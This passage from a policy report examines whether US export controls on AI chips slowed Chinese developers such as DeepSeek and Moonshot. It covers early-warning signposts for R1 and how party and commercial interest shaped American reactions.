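| November 2026 | It required licences to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The H200 is a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, so the January rule gave Chinese companies a possible legal route to chips several times as powerful as the H20. In August 2025, just as Washington was allowing H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials had warned companies not to buy the chip, citing security and quality, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Either government could therefore have caused a Chinese company's shortage of H20s that autumn.

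The most important gap in the chip limits for most of this period was probably that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Washington did not replace the AI Diffusion Framework's limits on such renting until 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on.

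The limit is low enough to matter. If each chip ran as fast as those in V3's cluster, 750 chips would take about five months to repeat V3's training and more than 14 months to repeat V4 Pro's. A company could rent from several data centres at once, but it would struggle to run one large training job across them. The rule came too late to affect V4, so DeepSeek's record doesn't show whether it works.

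### Moonshot's rented chips

Moonshot worked under the same American rules as DeepSeek and did not slow down. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Moonshot described K3 as approaching the performance of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), and scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind the frontier.

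DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, while Moonshot rented computing power and preferred foreign providers. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development. If the report is right, K3 is evidence that chips matter a great deal and that the controls in force until November 2026 did not stop a Chinese company from renting them abroad.

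Reuters reported on 26 November 2026 that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, a claim The Business Times attributes to people familiar with the matter. K3's successor, otherwise due in about January 2027, might not appear until the middle of that year. According to the same reporting, as summarised in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, was trying to rent more in Europe, and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. One source said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

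This is better evidence about overseas chips than anything in DeepSeek's record, because it links a particular rule to an expected delay. But it is a forecast by unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect, and it assumes that Moonshot loses foreign access completely. Safeguards against distillation were tightening at the same time, so even a late K4 would not show how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

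### Did China get millions of chips?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips available to Chinese companies. The dies that TSMC made for Huawei could provide about as much computing power for running models as 450,000 H100s. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips involving a company called Megaspeed, some of which may have ended up in China. At $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 300,000 to 600,000 chips. Even if all of them had reached China, they and the Huawei dies together would equal about a million H100s at most. That total excludes the H20s that Nvidia sold legally, the chips Huawei has made since, and the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

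The Megaspeed reports partly fit Amodei's view that $10 billion of smuggling would be hard to hide, since journalists and policymakers did find out about the deals, but only afterwards. His larger prediction remains untested because it runs to the end of 2027 and depends on AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which had not clearly arrived by December 2026. His count of one near-frontier company in China has held up less well, since by 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI were also releasing models within months of the frontier.

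### How much should this change anyone's mind?

Take someone who, after R1, thought it equally likely that the controls were failing and that they were working slowly. Suppose DeepSeek's slower progress had a 60 percent chance of happening if the controls were working slowly and a 40 percent chance if they were failing. Suppose Moonshot's steady progress had a 30 percent chance in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second. These numbers are rough judgements. The odds that the controls were failing would then change as follows:

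- After DeepSeek's record: 1 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.67, or a 40 percent chance.
- After Moonshot's as well: 0.67 × (0.5 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.11, or a 53 percent chance.

The two companies' records almost cancel out, so this person ends up close to where they started. But "the controls are working" combines two claims, that a lack of chips slows a capable company and that American rules cause such a lack. The evidence supports the first and counts against the second. The table lists them separately, along with the other two explanations of R1, and starts each at 50 percent.

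| Claim | Chance of the later evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lack of chips slowed DeepSeek after R1 | 60% | 25% | 71% |
| Until November 2026, the rules kept Chinese companies from getting enough restricted chips for a near-frontier model | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| V3's low cost was ordinary progress | 60% | 45% | 57% |
| Copying explains most of DeepSeek's success | 50% | 50% | 50% |

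The third claim is now slightly better supported, because DeepSeek used three times as much computing power for V4 as for V3, and Amodei had expected companies to spend their savings on more computing power. The case for the fourth is unchanged, because DeepSeek's later releases reveal almost nothing new about how much it copied.

The first result is fairly secure because it depends mainly on DeepSeek's own papers. The second depends heavily on anonymous accounts of rented and smuggled chips. If it turned out that Moonshot had trained K3 mostly on chips it could lawfully have imported into China, confidence in the second result should rise back towards 50 percent.

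## What would a well-chosen set of signposts have shown beforehand?

Public information pointed to a cheap Chinese model nearly as capable as the best American ones well before January 2025. Washington could have tracked six indicators, five of which crossed a reasonable threshold before DeepSeek released R1 because of something a Chinese company had built or bought. The first crossed it 17 months before the release. The same indicators would have raised at least three false alarms, and they gave no warning of the stock-market fall or the political reaction.

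### What makes a good signpost

Dewar's 1993 report defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". It can be hard to judge when an indication is clear. For example, Army planners had assumed that the United States would go on acting as the world's policeman, but the United Nations might take over that role. One UN intervention would not show that it had. In Dewar's view, even UN interventions in the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt, so planners must judge how many cases are enough. New weapons are easier to track because engineers demonstrate a weapon before an army fields it, and the usual interval between the two gives a rough timetable.

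Dewar's best example comes from Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas would stay expensive. Prices could collapse if European governments dropped an informal agreement that limited the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets to 35 percent, which they would do only if relations with Moscow improved. Shell's planners therefore listed people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

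That appointment passes four tests of a good signpost. It was visible years before the gas market opened. It was much less likely if the assumption was true, since a Soviet leader with no plans for reform would probably not have chosen Aganbegyan. It was hard to fake. And it was relevant to a decision, because Shell could still cut the cost of the platform.

How early a signpost must appear depends on the decision. Dewar advises planners to ask whether they will have any warning that an assumption is failing, and whether the warning will give them enough time to act. If not, and if they could not act quickly after the assumption failed, they should consider acting at once.

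### Six signposts and their thresholds

Each signpost below tests one of the five assumptions behind American strategy.

| Signpost | Assumption it tests | Threshold | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of H800-class chips sold to China | 3. Controls bite in time | Several companies can each buy 10,000 | Whether to tighten the chip rule |
| Price of Chinese models at a given ability | 4. Followers only | Less than a third of the price of a similar American model, without a subsidy | Whether to study and copy the technique |
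| Capability lag | 1. Lead of years | Under 12 months | Whether to plan for a rival with equal models |
| Time taken to reproduce a new American method | 1. Lead of years | Under six months | Whether to rely on keeping methods secret |
| Compute needed for GPT-4's ability | 2. Very large amounts of the best chips | Under a tenth of what GPT-4 needed | Whether controls should target single models or total computing capacity |
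| Best open-weight model's distance from the frontier | 5. Best models stay closed | Under 12 months | Whether controls on closed models' weights are worth having |

Anyone who sets thresholds after R1 can choose ones that its predecessors are already known to have crossed. The best protection against this hindsight is to take the thresholds from documents written before R1, which is possible for four of the six.

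The 10,000-chip figure comes from the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, which in May 2023 described 10,000 A100s as the commonly accepted minimum for training a large model from scratch. The price threshold is based on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that compute requirements fall roughly threefold each year. If price follows compute, a model at a third of the usual price is about a year ahead of that trend.

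The 12-month lag is half of the "couple years" that Eric Schmidt gave in 2023. TIME reported in November 2024 that Epoch AI had put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. No earlier document suggests a threshold for the other two signposts, so six months and one-tenth are round numbers chosen after the outcome was known.

### The readings before R1

The first warning came from chip orders. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun cited a *Financial Times* report of 9 August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. That is an average of 25,000 per company, two and a half times the supposed minimum of 10,000.

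The table gives the date on which each signpost crossed its threshold and stayed across it.

| Signpost | Date | Event | Source | Warning before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | 9 August 2023 | Four companies order about 100,000 A800s | *Financial Times*, via The Sun | 17 months |
| Price | May 2024 | DeepSeek sells V2 at a seventh of the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B | Interview in ChinaTalk | 8 months |
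| Capability lag | 19 September 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B reaches the level of GPT-4o, then four months old | Scores later compiled by Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Reproduction time | 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews a reasoning model 69 days after o1-preview | DeepSeek's announcement | 2 months |
| Compute for GPT-4's ability | 12 December 2024 | Microsoft's Phi-4 needs about a twentieth; no Chinese model gets below a tenth | Scores later compiled by Epoch AI | 6 weeks |
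| Open-weight distance | 26 December 2024 | V3 passes GPT-4o, then seven months old | DeepSeek's paper on V3 | 25 days |

#### Chips

The purchase that mattered most for DeepSeek, High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, came before any of these orders. 暗涌Waves described it in a May 2023 interview with Liang Wenfeng and wrote that, on computing power alone, the fund could have trained its own ChatGPT before the big technology companies. Liang said his new company would replicate GPT-4 and study how it worked.

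By October 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s had been shipped to China. This is the only one of the six signposts that Washington visibly acted on. A revised rule, described on 18 October in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023), stopped further sales of both chips, but it came too late for those already in China. Fortune reported that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and that the rule affected more than $5 billion in orders for 2024.

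The threshold of 10,000 chips was probably too high. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, although an H800 is faster than an A100. The signpost also became less useful after October 2023, when restricted chips could reach China only illegally. Epoch AI is uncertain how much smuggling has gone undetected and how many of the diverted chips ended up in China.

#### Prices

DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2. In an interview translated by ChinaTalk, the journalist put this at about a seventh of the cost of Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama is the fairer comparison, since Meta had released it only weeks earlier. At a threefold improvement a year, a sevenfold saving should take about 21 months. The comparison assumes that V2 was roughly as good as Llama, but the interview includes no test scores to confirm this.

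A low price doesn't prove that a model is cheap to run, because a company can sell at a loss. ByteDance cut the price of its flagship model to match that of DeepSeek's V2, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut prices. Liang said that the large companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were losing money on subsidies, while DeepSeek made a small profit. He had an interest in saying so, but V2's weights were open, so outsiders could run the model and estimate the cost.

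V2 was also relevant to the belief that Chinese laboratories only follow others. DeepSeek designed V2's compressed cache itself, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, applied the training set-up from DeepSeek's paper to his own models. Anyone checking by July 2024 had a reason to doubt the belief, although one engineer's choice does not refute it.

#### Test scores

On Epoch AI's index, Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.3, slightly above the 128.5 of the first GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 129 days earlier. That gap may understate Qwen's lag, because Epoch gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a single score of 132.3 for versions from May and September 2024, and dates it to February. If the earliest version was already good enough to earn that score, GPT-4o never led, and Qwen2.5-72B was about ten months behind, counting from GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. Both estimates of the lag are below 12 months.

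After Chinese developers had needed 14 months to match GPT-4, their lag seemed to shrink very quickly, partly because American models had improved slowly. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 but scored less than three points higher, so a developer that matched GPT-4 had nearly matched GPT-4o too, and a lead of many months could disappear quickly.

Nobody could look up these numbers in 2024, because Epoch had not yet built the index. Officials would have had to compare published test results themselves. Schmidt drew the right conclusion from Qwen's models that November.

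The readings for open models depend even more on the choice of test. TIME reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Epoch's later index would put the crossing in September 2024 at the latest, since Qwen2.5-72B was open-weight. The table uses December because Epoch's published estimate of the lag was still about a year in November.

Later analyses disagree about how far open models then lagged behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds that it was widest, at 9.8 months, when V3 came out less than four weeks before R1. One reason may be that R1, unlike V3, was a reasoning model. Both estimates are under a year, so the result is the same with either, but a six-month threshold would have produced opposite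 results.

#### Compute

The compute signpost is the weakest of the six as a warning about China. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came closest to the threshold among Chinese models, reaching GPT-4's level in June 2024 with a seventh of the compute. V3 used about a sixth and was much better. Phi-4 crossed the threshold, but it is American, and Epoch's confidence interval for its score is more than 13 points wide.

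The underlying trend was more useful than the threshold. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and V3 came out 21.4 months after it. At Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, matching GPT-4 by then would have taken:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2^(21.4 ÷ 8) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek used almost exactly this amount to pretrain V3. The match is partly luck, because the estimate's margin of error runs from 1.1 to 7.3 × 10²⁴ and V3 was better than GPT-4. Even so, anyone could have worked out in the spring of 2024 that a model as good as GPT-4 would cost single-digit millions of dollars to train by the end of the year.

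### From o1-preview to R1

The time DeepSeek took to reproduce OpenAI's reasoning method is the clearest case, because every date is public.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Chinese developers had taken 14 months to match GPT-4, and that precedent, the best available, suggested they would match o1-preview in November 2025.

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. In the terms Dewar used for weapons, DeepSeek had now demonstrated the model and would field it when it released the weights, as it had promised to do.

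The preview did well on three of the four tests of a good signpost:

- It came 61 days before R1.
- It would have been very unlikely if OpenAI's method had really been years ahead of its foreign competitors.
- It was fairly hard to fake. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report and withheld the weights, but anyone could type a new problem into its website and see whether the model solved it.

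It failed the fourth, because nobody in Washington is known to have decided beforehand what to do if it happened.

A simple forecast became possible two weeks later, when OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December. If DeepSeek stayed 69 days behind, it would match the new model on 12 February 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, 130 days after o1-preview and 23 days earlier than forecast. A forecast that applied the GPT-4 precedent to the full o1 would have been wrong by more than a year.

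Sixty-one days is too short to write an export rule, given that officials had known about the flaw in the first chip rule for ten months before they fixed it. But sixty-one days was long enough to reconsider a rule that was about to come out. On 15 January 2025, eight weeks after the preview, the Commerce Department issued controls on closed models' weights that made sense only if open models stayed well behind. By then, DeepSeek had already announced that it would openly release the weights of a model in o1's class.

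### False alarms

Signposts that always give warning are useless, so false alarms matter as much as correct ones. By the strictest standard, an alarm is false if the next comparable reading moved in the opposite direction.

By that rule, one model would have caused two false alarms. On 2 November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B with open weights. Epoch AI scores it at 117.3, level with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it dates to November 2022. That 11-month gap crosses the thresholds for both capability lag and open models. Chinese developers then took 14 months to reach the next level, GPT-4's, and Meta took 16 months to reach it with an open model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate machine-learning test, also finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

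ByteDance's price cut in May 2024 is a third false alarm, if Liang was right that it reflected a subsidy rather than a cheaper technique. A fourth case, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from April 2024, is debatable. It used a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute and scored within a point of GPT-4's June 2023 version, but well below the March 2023 version. If the June version had been the standard, the compute alarm would have been triggered nearly eight months sooner.

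That makes ten alarms between August 2023 and December 2024, of which three were false and one was doubtful. The true number of false alarms is probably higher, because Epoch has no score for several Chinese models of the period, including Qwen1.5-72B and DeepSeek's first large model.

Almost any alarm comes true eventually, so the lag's fall below 12 months the following September is weak grounds for calling the Yi-34B alarm early rather than false. Whether three in ten is acceptable depends on the response to each alarm. If a few engineers had spent a month studying each one, the false alarms would have cost little, but a new export rule after each would have been expensive for American companies.

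If officials had waited for the evidence from chips, prices and test scores to agree, they would have avoided acting on Yi-34B and still had a warning on 19 September 2024, four months before R1. But such a rule is easy to devise in hindsight.

The choice of what to track raises the same problem. The six signposts used here look good partly because they were chosen after R1 had made them interesting. A planner in 2022 might sensibly have counted leading AI researchers returning to China from American universities and companies, or the money Chinese start-ups raised from investors. Neither would have drawn attention to DeepSeek. Liang told his interviewer that nobody on V2's team had come back from overseas, and High-Flyer paid for everything.

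### Who saw it coming

Several people had picked out DeepSeek by the summer of 2024, mostly because they had read its papers. According to the interview in ChinaTalk, SemiAnalysis's chief analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said DeepSeek had hired remarkable talent and that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. After the November preview, ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and passed on SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chip stock. It also wrote that the new model had beaten o1, though DeepSeek claimed only to have matched o1-preview.

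SemiAnalysis warned about the US export controls in September 2023, 16 months before R1, in an article headlined "China AI & Semiconductors Rise: US Sanctions Have Failed". A month later, it judged that the revised rule closed most of the loopholes.

These observers noticed the right company, but none of the remarks quoted here is a testable forecast of what its models would be able to do by a given date. The remarks are also easier to remember because DeepSeek succeeded. According to the interview, seven Chinese start-ups were building large models in mid-2024, and people who praised the other six have had less reason to mention it since. Liang expected only two or three of those six to survive.

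The early observers all read technical papers and Chinese-language interviews, which contained the important facts months before American newspapers reported them. The 10,000 A100s, the plan to replicate GPT-4 and the complaint about chip bans all came from two interviews with one Chinese publication.

### What the signposts could not predict

By early December 2024, the six readings supported a fairly specific forecast. Within about three months, a Chinese company, probably DeepSeek, would release an open-weight model close to o1 in ability, built on a base model that had cost a few million dollars to train. The predicted ability was based on the preview, the open weights on DeepSeek's promise to release them, and the cost on the long-run trend.

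No signpost in the set pointed to DeepSeek's app overtaking ChatGPT in the American App Store. The available evidence suggested the opposite, since DeepSeek was the only one of the seven start-ups that had not built consumer products.

The signposts would not have predicted Nvidia's 17 percent fall either. Investors were reacting to a training cost for V3 that DeepSeek had published 32 days earlier, on 26 December. Signposts about technology can show that an assumption is weakening, but not when many people will notice. The political reaction depended on that attention, and on the coincidence that R1 came out on the day of a presidential inauguration.

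Before R1's release, DeepSeek had published its papers, prices and a preview, and newspapers had reported the chip orders. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls R1 a "forcing event" that revealed how much of the competition had been happening out of view, but that describes how Washington and Wall Street experienced the release.

### Indicators proposed since

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, now officially tracks foreign AI for the American government. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Its other tasks, according to its parent agency, NIST, include assessing how widely people adopt foreign AI and the state of international competition.

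CAISI's tests are much harder to fake than the public scores available in 2024, because CAISI chooses its tests in advance and includes some that are not public. CAISI has also become faster. It published its results on R1 more than eight months after that model's release, and its results on V4 one week after release.

It also measures price better, by the cost of completing a task instead of the cost per token. In September 2025 NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By the following spring the advantage had mostly moved to DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

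CAISI can test a model only once it exists, however, so its work gives less warning than chip orders or a published technique. Its published mandate also sets no threshold for action, so no official would have to respond if the lag fell from eight months to three.

JPMorganChase's framework is much broader. It divides the competition into seven areas (policy, hardware, models and software, finance, socioeconomics, energy, and military and security) and lists developments to watch in each. This corrects a weakness of the six signposts, which omit electricity and investment. China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice the American total, and a shift in either country's power supply could affect AI development years before the effect appears in test scores.

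Its watchlists for hardware, models, energy and finance are mostly open questions, such as whether Chinese chipmakers can expand advanced production without the best lithography machines, and they include no thresholds for deciding when the answer is yes. Some developments could also mean opposite things. JPMorganChase notes that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, and suggests that this could reflect either pressure to make money or growing confidence in their own technology. If the trend continues, a reader will not know whether China is getting weaker or stronger. Dewar found the same ambiguity in the UN example.

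Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks a narrower question, how quickly frontier abilities become available to everyone. In October 2026 it put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. It also reported a test in which an open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Browser makers can act on this result without converting it into a lag in months, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

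## How did party and interest shape the conclusions people drew?

Almost every prominent American in the debate took R1 as support for a policy they already favoured. Party explains only part of this. Only Republicans blamed President Biden's AI policy for DeepSeek's progress. But on export controls, the larger dispute, both sides included Republicans and Democrats, and most of them had taken their position before R1 came out.

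Two letters about the AI Diffusion Framework, each from a Republican and a Democrat, took opposite sides. On 19 December 2024 the leaders of the Senate commerce committee, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, urged the Biden administration to slow down. Grant's *Cantwell, Cruz* reports their argument that foreign buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Huawei. Two weeks later the leaders of the House Select Committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged the commerce secretary to go ahead. The committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Express Support and Call For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025) records that they wanted a stricter rule, with no advanced chips for any country that hosts a Chinese military base.

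### Positions before and after R1

| Who | Before R1 | After R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | July 2024: party platform promises to repeal Biden's executive order on AI | 27 January 2025: R1 is a wake-up call and could be "positive" | None on regulation; on chips, tighter in April 2025 and looser from July |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | October 2023: complains that Biden's order ends a free market in AI software | January 2025: R1 shows Trump was right to repeal it | None |
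| Senator Cruz (R) | 19 December 2024: opposes caps on chip exports | 29 January 2025: blames Biden's AI policies | None |
| Senator Hawley (R) | September 2023: proposes limits on AI exports to China | January 2025: introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Further in the same direction |
| Senator Warren (D) | No earlier statement quoted here | 3 February 2025: R1 is "an export control failure" | Unknown |
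| Senator Schumer (D) | May 2024: proposes $32 billion a year for AI research | 28 January 2025: China is catching up, so Congress should invest and legislate | More urgent, same policy |
| Representative Moolenaar (R) | 5 December 2024: complains of loopholes in chip rules | 30 January 2025: asks for controls on the H20 | Same policy, new target |
| Representative Krishnamoorthi (D) | 2 January 2025: supports the Diffusion Framework | 30 January 2025: asks for controls on the H20 | Same policy, new target |
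| Nvidia | January 2025: calls the framework "misguided" | January 2025: DeepSeek's chips were lawful, and running its models takes many more | None |
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since 2019 | 31 January 2025: chief executive doubts that policy | Towards open models |
| Anthropic | October 2024: chief executive wants to restrict rivals' chips | January 2025: controls matter even more | Slightly further in the same direction |
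| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | 2014: argues that innovators should not need permission | 8 April 2025: admits surprise and says China has caught up | On China's ability, not on regulation |
| Rush Doshi, Council on Foreign Relations | Until 2024: works on China policy in Biden's White House | 31 January 2025: too early to weaken controls | None visible |

Public statements probably make people look more stubborn than they are, because politicians seldom announce that they were wrong. The clearest change of position was OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company would have a smaller lead than in earlier years. He also said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, though not all his colleagues agreed. These admissions could only hurt OpenAI with investors, so they are more credible than its complaint that DeepSeek had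 copied it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model.

Thierer (2025), whose think tank favours free markets, told a House subcommittee that he was as stunned as its members. Few other experts said anything like this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that his company had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. R1 added one Chinese company to his count of those near the frontier, but his case for export controls did not depend on that count. He wanted America to be far enough ahead to have time for safety work. With a two-year lead, he said, it might use six months to make its own models safe. He added that he had long believed this but had never said so publicly, which makes the claim hard to check.

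### Did the split follow party?

| Reading in early 2025 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI policy held American companies back | Cruz, Sacks | None of those compared here |
| Gaps in the chip rules helped DeepSeek | Hawley, Moolenaar | Warren, Krishnamoorthi |
| Not yet clear what DeepSeek had achieved | Cornyn | Warner |

Party predicts well who blamed regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. Transformer reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made a similar complaint in Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

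This is a weak explanation of R1. The order mainly required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level few if any released models had reached. OpenAI also built o1 while the order was in force.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote jointly to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, that it was "beyond dispute" that DeepSeek was a failure of export controls (Warren and Hawley, 2025). They said Nvidia had lobbied the Biden administration into delaying its correction of the 2022 chip rule, so Warren was blaming an administration of her own party. They wanted Lutnick to strengthen the Diffusion Framework, restrict the H20 and hire senior staff with no ties to industry. They also wrote that DeepSeek should not have been able to get its chips, but selling the H800 to China was legal until October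 2023.

Republicans disagreed among themselves even on the evening of 27 January. The Hill's *Trump* reported that at a party dinner in Miami, Trump suggested cheaper AI might save American companies billions. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also there, had accused China that day of stealing intellectual property to get ahead in AI. Axios ran the headline *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"*. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that DeepSeek seemed to have blindsided the administration, which may explain why Trump and Johnson responded differently.

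The senators in the third row were more cautious. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed. John Cornyn, a Republican, said China might be lying or might have found a technique that needed fewer chips. Cornyn thought DeepSeek's open release could be good for American companies, while Warner worried about security. An observer could not have predicted these views from the senators' parties.

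The Diffusion Framework continued to divide Republicans. In April 2025 Senators Roger Wicker and Pete Ricketts asked Lutnick to withdraw it (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In May Cruz, who still wanted wider sales of American AI abroad, told a hearing that Trump would rescind the rule (TechTarget, *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*). But in July Warren joined the Republican Mike Rounds in asking Trump to keep parts of it (The Hill, *Bipartisan senators push for Trump to keep portions of Biden-era AI rule*).

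In January Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had jointly asked for controls on the H20, but they wrote separately after Trump decided that month to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again. Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025) reports that Krishnamoorthi and several other Democrats, including Schumer and Warren, criticised the decision in letters to Lutnick. Moolenaar defended the earlier ban and asked how Commerce would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Hawley, who had called weak controls a dangerous mistake in February, now said only that the decision was "not my favorite thing" and that he was working on a bill about data centres. Party seems to have affected what these lawmakers wanted from a Republican president less than how harshly they criticised him.

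### Two press releases about one report

On 16 April 2025 the Select Committee's Republican majority and Democratic minority issued separate announcements of the same report on DeepSeek. Much of the text in the two announcements is identical, including a misspelling of Liang Wenfeng's name, so one side probably worked from the other's draft or both worked from a common one. This shared text makes the differences between the announcements easier to interpret.

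| Point | Republican release | Democratic release |
|---|---|---|
| Use of material taken unlawfully from American models | DeepSeek "was trained" on it | DeepSeek "was likely trained" on it |
| Censorship of DeepSeek's answers | More than 85 percent | Left out |
| Nvidia's "complicity" in getting round the chip rules | Included | Left out |
| The Trump administration's work to close a loophole | Included | Left out |

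The House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) is closer to the report, which called unlawful distillation "highly likely". The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) drops that qualification. Its 85 percent figure is also hard to believe as worded, because it covers all of DeepSeek's answers. The figure makes sense only for questions about subjects such as Taiwan and human rights.

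The praise for Trump is plainly partisan, but the other differences may not be. Democrats such as Warren were at least as hostile to Nvidia as Republicans were, so party does not explain why the Democratic staff left out the charge of complicity. They may have wanted a shorter release. Both parties also overstated the evidence by using the same heading, "Illicit Chip Procurement", above a sentence that said only that DeepSeek "may have" got its chips by evading controls.

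### Commercial interest and earlier beliefs

The companies' interpretations closely followed what they sold. In January 2025, Nvidia attacked the Diffusion Framework as a threat to American leadership and praised the first Trump administration. After R1's release, it called DeepSeek's work "an excellent AI advancement" that used only lawful computing power, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia calls DeepSeek an 'excellent AI advancement'*. It also said that running such models takes large numbers of chips, a point The Standard put in its headline, *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. The statement offered reassurance to investors who feared lower sales and to officials who might tighten the rules. When the administration revoked the framework in May, Nvidia predicted that the decision would create jobs and reduce the trade deficit, according to Nextgov's *Commerce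 rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI buy chips and sell access to models, so they lose no sales when their Chinese rivals' access to chips is limited. OpenAI also wanted looser copyright rules and government help with data centres. By Transformer's count, its comments on Trump's planned AI strategy mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal. OpenAI had been citing competition with China since long before R1. In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge project to build artificial general intelligence, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

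Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda* (2025) reported that some leading AI companies called for tighter controls after R1. Anthropic, at least, had not changed its mind, since Amodei had argued for restricting rivals' access to chips three months earlier. A company's statements do not show whether it believes an argument or merely profits from it. People who think computing power is decisive are likely to found companies that buy a lot of it, so their interests match their beliefs.

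Politicians are more informative here, because most of them don't sell chips or models. Warren and Hawley had both spent years attacking large technology companies, and both blamed Nvidia's lobbying. The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) described their letter as a "populist appeal". R1 also did not change Hawley's firm view of Chinese engineers. Six months after its release, he said he did not believe Beijing could "out-innovate" America, only steal from it. His remark is better evidence than any pre-R1 official document that people in Washington thought Chinese laboratories could only follow.

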